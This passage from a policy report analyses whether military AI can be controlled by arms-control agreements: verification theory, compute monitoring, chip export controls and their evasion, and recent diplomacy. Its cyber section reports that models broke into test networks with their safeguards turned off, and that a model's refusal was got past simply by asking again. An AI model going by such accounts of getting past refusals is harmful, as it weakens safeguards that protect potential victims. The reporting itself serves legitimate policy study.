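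The wider data set is less conclusive. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. But they made these judgments themselves, reducing several features of each technology to "high" or "low." They also deliberately hold politics constant, so the theory does not cover whether governments wanted a limit. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and one is motor vehicles, for which their table lists no proposed agreement.

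A bigger difficulty is that Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the group with a detection problem, although both technologies have the same scores for the period since 1953. Military uses of both are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are rare in armed forces and common in industry. Chemical weapons have an intrusive inspection regime, which the chemical industry helped to shape so that it protected trade secrets. Biological weapons have none, and Daley notes that negotiations for one failed partly because of ordinary political disputes, including over export controls. The comparison suggests that wide civilian use does not rule out inspections. But AI is a harder case than chemistry because armed forces use it widely too.

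### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and call the challenges of controlling it "insurmountable." Any sign of a system's purpose will probably be in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But armed forces and companies are building AI into so much else that even a limited inspection could reveal secrets about other weapons or products.

This forecast goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data, because they describe AI as an enabling technology and left such technologies out of the 24 they studied. In an online appendix, they briefly score some of the excluded technologies. They rate electricity, internal combustion engines, semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they don't count the lack of treaties on these technologies as support for their theory, since states had little to gain from restraint.

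The appendix also describes an attempt to inspect general-purpose industry. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors to check that German factories were not producing weapons. They were instructed to separate machinery for general use from machinery for war material, but many machines could do both, and one firm made artillery under cover of its railway business. The inspectors had trouble detecting violations even though Germany, having lost the war, could not easily keep them out.

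AI software creates a similar problem even when it runs on an obvious weapon, as in Horowitz's example of the Reaper drone (MQ-9). Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* describes the MQ-9 as a remotely piloted aircraft that can also operate autonomously, so the piloted and autonomous versions may be the same aircraft rather than two that look alike. An inspector could not learn how the owner chose targets by counting Reapers.

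AI may also make other weapons harder to recognize. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe imagine a cargo ship that navigates by AI and carries hidden missile launchers. Because it would not need to house a crew, such a warship could look like any other freighter, and the observation that sufficed for the naval treaties would no longer work. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to run on distinct hardware or carry a technical watermark. This would help honest governments show which of their systems were military. A government could still cheat by leaving the watermark off, although a common standard might make that harder.

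The theory has different implications for different parts of AI. This report applies it below to three cases that Vaynman and Volpe did not score.

Targeting software belongs in the dead zone. An outside observer sees only the weapon, though an inspector who could read the code and training data might recognize their purpose. Military use is widespread. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Disclosure is the more serious obstacle, because an inspector who understood the software might also learn how to fool it.

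A general-purpose model is even harder to monitor. Even an inspector with complete access to its parameters could not tell whether it was military, since the same model can answer customers' questions or analyze intelligence. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that the more general a model is, the harder it is to tell its civilian uses from its military ones. The best evidence would be records of what people asked the model to do, which armies and companies have strong reasons to keep secret.

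A large training cluster is easier to find, because thousands of advanced chips need a great deal of power and cooling, but finding it does not reveal its purpose. Hickey considers compute the most promising of a model's inputs for telling civilian from military work, but notes that computers meant for climate models can also run military simulations. If a treaty allowed civilian training and banned military training, the cluster would be in the dead zone too. If the treaty covered every large training run regardless of purpose, inspectors would not have to tell civilian from military training, and the main problem would be disclosure, as with warships. But such a rule would burden civilian developers, the same objection Ng makes to regulating motors.

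### Four ways to verify a limit

Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways to verify limits on military AI. The most direct is to let inspectors examine a system's software. Inspections could expose the system's weaknesses, and the owner could still change the code afterward. A monitoring device could report any change, but a routine update just before a conflict might then look like cheating. Manufacturers could instead build an approved program into hardware that nobody can rewrite.

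Even with access, inspectors would need something reliable to measure. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

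A treaty could also limit weapons by their physical characteristics. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not AI controlled them. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But armed forces would have to give up some weapons that nobody objected to, and this approach cannot cover software that has no physical form of its own, such as a program for planning operations.

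States could also regulate behavior that other states can see, such as how an armed autonomous ship acts near other vessels. Vaynman and Volpe recommend concentrating on behavior when a technology is in the dead zone, though they concede that states could respond only after a violation had done its damage. A software update could also change a system's behavior overnight, and some uses can't be seen from outside. For example, a rival probably could not observe what part AI played in a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

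The remaining option is to control computing hardware. Lamberth and Scharre find this attractive because it can work even if some chips get past the controls, since a violator would need many of them to train a leading model. But the controls are much less effective after training, because a trained model takes little computing power to run and copies are hard to contain. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked onto the website 4chan despite the company's attempt to restrict access.

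### Monitoring large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes what monitoring might involve for the United States and China. In his example, each country must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and let monitors check it. Neither has to stop training, and both gain warning that makes surprise less likely. He assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If Hendrycks and his colleagues are right that a small lead could become one, the leader would have little reason to take part.

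National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. A joint technical body would compare reports of chip use with inventories and other evidence, and request access to a site if something looked wrong. To confirm that a training run had stayed below the threshold, it might need to know how many chips the site had, how they were connected, how busy they were, how much data moved between them, and some details of the training itself.

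The same facts would show how quickly a country could mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks were, and which sites did national-security work. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments. Outage records could show how reliable the country's computers were.

Better technology may not solve this problem, even though satellites and remote sensors can reveal activity without putting inspectors inside a building. Daley points out that analysts with AI tools could combine a narrow report with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and supply-chain data, and infer things that nobody had agreed to share. They could also store the reports and study them years later with better tools. A government that feared this would share less, leaving its rival less certain that it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could then demand more intrusive checks, which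 would increase the fear of spying.

This argument is about incentives, and there is no agreement on compute to test it against. The missile talks of the 1970s suggest that better monitoring can also help, since satellites let each superpower check the other without entering its territory. The danger is greatest when the monitored country itself has to hand over the data. How much it gives away also depends on what the treaty limits. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, assume that inspectors of a general-purpose model would probably need its algorithms and training data. Inspectors who only had to check the size of a training run would need much less.

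Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the fact being verified from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. Chips might use cryptography to confirm how much computation they had done without revealing the training process. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. But he considers it conjecture that such methods would withstand a national intelligence service across a whole agreement.

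Even with perfect monitoring, a compute threshold for declaring training runs would go out of date. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a capability that first required a run at the threshold would need one-sixteenth as much compute three years later, and a laboratory could develop it without declaring anything. Negotiators could lower the threshold, but that would bring many more ordinary projects under monitoring. A country might also avoid the threshold by splitting a large run among several companies or countries.

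A rule about training would also not cover capabilities gained when a model is used. Reasoning models can spend more computation on a problem before answering, and Daley observes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. Heavy use also requires chips, so an inventory of clusters would show who had the capacity for it, but not what they were doing with it.

Governments would therefore have to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents argued that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side emphasized the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects similar disputes over compute and proposes joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. He cites the Group of Scientific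 Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He says AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

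## What has happened since 2018: the spread of AI, chip controls and agreements

Since Horowitz described his two possible futures in 2018, AI models have spread fast, but only American and Chinese companies make the strongest ones.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. By that measure, American developers built every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, also lead open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at four months in early 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the seven-month and four-month averages largely describe the same companies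 over different periods.

Other measures make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart. A gap this small is compatible with a lag of several months, because that much progress may add only a few points on a test on which the leading models already score near the maximum.

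Results also depend on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public.

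Even eight months is far shorter than Russia's 20-year lag behind Britain in electricity. But Epoch AI's index covers only what the best model can do, whereas Ding and Dafoe were interested in how far a whole economy had electrified. An army that downloads a good model may still need decades to reorganize around it.

Events since 2018 fit Horowitz's future in which commercial AI drives military AI better than they fit his other one. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that tells US forces to put leading models into operational use within 30 days of their public release. According to press reports collected in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026), American forces used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran. This was hours after the Pentagon had barred military contractors from doing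 business with Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute arose because the government relied on a commercial supplier for military AI instead of building its own.

Two details fit less well. Horowitz imagined close competition among firms in many countries, but so far the firms competing closely come from only two. Claude was also used in Iran as part of the Maven Smart System, a military platform from Palantir. A rival that downloads an equally capable model does not get the platform or the intelligence that goes into it, so some military AI can still be kept from rivals even though the models inside it cannot.

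### Chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules set limits on a chip's performance, and Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just below them. A year later, the government extended the rules to cover those versions. The ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by referring to a weapon's purpose, but chip controls can't do the same because customs officers can't check what a chip will be used for.

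In 2025 the Trump administration partly reversed the policy and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip of its older Hopper generation. The chips were to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

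The main obstacle by then was China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials admitted the first deliveries in August, case by case, and that each buyer had to keep most of its US-licensed chips outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry, even though Nvidia's chips are better. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the third quarter, but *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that it has since stopped shipping them.

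The H200 episode is therefore a poor test of whether a state can withhold chips, because for months the buyer refused them. But it supports Horowitz and Kahn's expectation that controls would push China to make substitutes. James says Chinese-made chips already dominate the Chinese market. However, dominating a protected market is easier than matching Nvidia, and a country can be self-sufficient in chips and still train weaker models.

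Evidence of evasion is stronger for newer chips, though it is not proof. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. But a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted in the article, says the training may have taken place in data centers outside China, in which case nobody needed to smuggle chips.

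In November 2026, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from using such rentals at data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. They also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company.

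The new rule bears out Ng's complaint about regulating motors. The United States now restricts chip sales to five countries besides China in order to keep chips from China, though most buyers in those five countries presumably have nothing to do with the Chinese armed forces. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. Restricting uranium sales rarely costs that much, because so few businesses need uranium.

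The controls did not stop China from building advanced AI. It is less clear whether they slowed it down. Chinese companies are short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind. The causes listed include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

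But American companies might have outspent Chinese ones without any controls, because they have more money to invest. Epoch AI's comparison also begins in 2023, after the controls did, so it doesn't include the earlier gap. And the shortage of compute has held Chinese companies back less than one might expect. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), as the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models. A tenfold advantage in spending may therefore produce a lead of well under a year.

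This is roughly what Horowitz and Kahn expected of export controls. A delay of several months is a modest gain, but it could be decisive if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about an intelligence recursion.

### Withdrawing a finished model

In June 2026 the US government went beyond chips and used export controls on AI models themselves. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Officially the government has only a voluntary framework for examining models before release, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as licensing in practice.

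The withdrawal is evidence that a general-purpose technology can still be controlled once it exists. Anthropic's customers reach its closed models over the internet, much as a household gets power from a utility, and whoever runs the service can cut them off. An open-weight model is more like a generator that the customer has already taken home. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban a customer.

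So a government can hold back the newest closed models made by companies under its jurisdiction, but only until a comparable open-weight model exists, which on the figures above takes less than a year. American policy has not addressed this gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the voluntary framework includes reviews of some closed models for hacking ability but apparently does not cover open ones.

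The withdrawal was also not arms control in the usual sense, because one government gave an order to one of its own companies and did not need a rival's consent. It shows that a state can restrict a model, but not whether two hostile states could agree to do so.

### When an enabler can attack by itself

Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI is not a weapon at all is harder to defend now than it was in 2025. On December 1, 2026, the UK institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two general-purpose OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weakness in it. In April, a model had only just managed to beat one of the institute's small, weakly defended networks.

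This weakens the comparison with motors. A motor cannot hurt a distant target until someone adds a frame, an explosive and a guidance system, and those additions make the weapon recognizable. A model that can break into networks needs little more than an instruction and a connection. Ng's rule of regulating applications is hard to follow when the application may be one request typed by a user.

A defender of Horowitz and Kahn can reply that the test was artificial. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company would be harder to attack. This reply is sound for now, but relying on it is risky given the speed of progress since April. Safeguards also protect people only from attackers who use closed models. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models,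 and when DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers simply asked again.

Another reply is that breaking in and keeping intruders out require the same skill. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch AI found a case that favors the attacker, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

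The best reply is Horowitz's own definition, which classifies a technology by its purpose. A truck is still a means of transport even though it can be used to kill a crowd of people. By this definition, a general-purpose model is an enabler even if it is very good at hacking. But the definition doesn't account for how dangerous the model is, and governments restrict things because they are dangerous.

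In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and described the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in dangerous cyber skills, and that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on key tests. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind those models at hacking. Controls that delay the spread of a dangerous skill by half a year are worth having if defenders use the time to prepare.

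### What governments have agreed

Governments have done less about military AI through agreements than through export controls. Since 2023 they have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each with a non-binding text for countries to endorse. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, report that about 60 countries endorsed each of the 2023 and 2024 texts. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the third (39 according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency*, 2026). The United States had endorsed both earlier texts and China the first, but neither endorsed the third.

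Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall mainly to politics. The Trump administration had unsettled American alliances, and governments unsure of their standing with the United States or China hesitated to sign statements that either might oppose. Just Security points to the text, which was more specific than its predecessors about how armed forces should buy and test AI. The governments that did not sign gave no official reasons, so both explanations may be right. If the more specific text did put governments off, that hurts the prospects for a treaty, which would have to be more specific still.

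Formal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and have moved slowly. The convention also produced the ban on blinding lasers, but armies did not depend on those weapons, whereas the armies fighting in Ukraine already rely on AI. Ariga writes that the negotiators have yet to define the weapons they are discussing. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different." The negotiators' latest three-year mandate ran until September 2026, with a review conference in November to decide what to do with their draft.

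The United States and China have come closest to a common rule on nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, both governments stated in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and nobody can verify compliance, for the reasons Horowitz gives about inspecting command software. Agreeing to it was also easy, since neither government had proposed letting a computer make that decision. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, which is not binding either.

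In their 2026 talks, the US and China said more about AI than they put in writing. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contains that promise. The promise would cover far more than nuclear weapons, so it matters that only one official has described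 it.

### Confidence-building measures or a treaty

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of an accident or misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. Other examples include notifications, codes of conduct and regular talks between officers. Horowitz and Kahn prefer such measures to a binding treaty for now. They argue that armed forces mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that UN talks about restrictions may lose touch with what those forces are already doing. They want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the REAIM summits even if the United States and China take little part, and to use them to help other countries develop rules and expertise.

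These measures suit a technology that is hard to inspect. A government can report that an autonomous boat has malfunctioned without revealing the boat's code, and governments don't have to agree on what counts as AI. But a government can meet every commitment and still field any weapon it wants.

That is the main complaint of people who want a treaty. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or have effects their users cannot adequately predict, and regulate the rest. Such a treaty would limit only particular applications, so AI's generality is no argument against it. Supporters can also point to A Coruña, where a purely voluntary text failed to keep the great powers involved. Hiebert, who argues for a code of conduct and accountability rules, thinks middle powers should develop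 them now and preserve them until the military powers see their value.

History offers little support for either camp. In the cases Lamberth and Scharre studied, fear of retaliation mattered more than an agreement's legal form, and a state cannot retaliate for a violation it cannot detect.

Ariga proposes a third approach that relies on the supply chain. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs, but depends on members such as the Netherlands and South Korea for equipment and manufacturing. Those members could require anyone who wants access to shared computing or joint projects to meet common standards for testing military AI and reporting incidents. They would then be using their control over an input to regulate how armed forces apply the technology. But the standards would bind only countries in the group, which does not include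 China.
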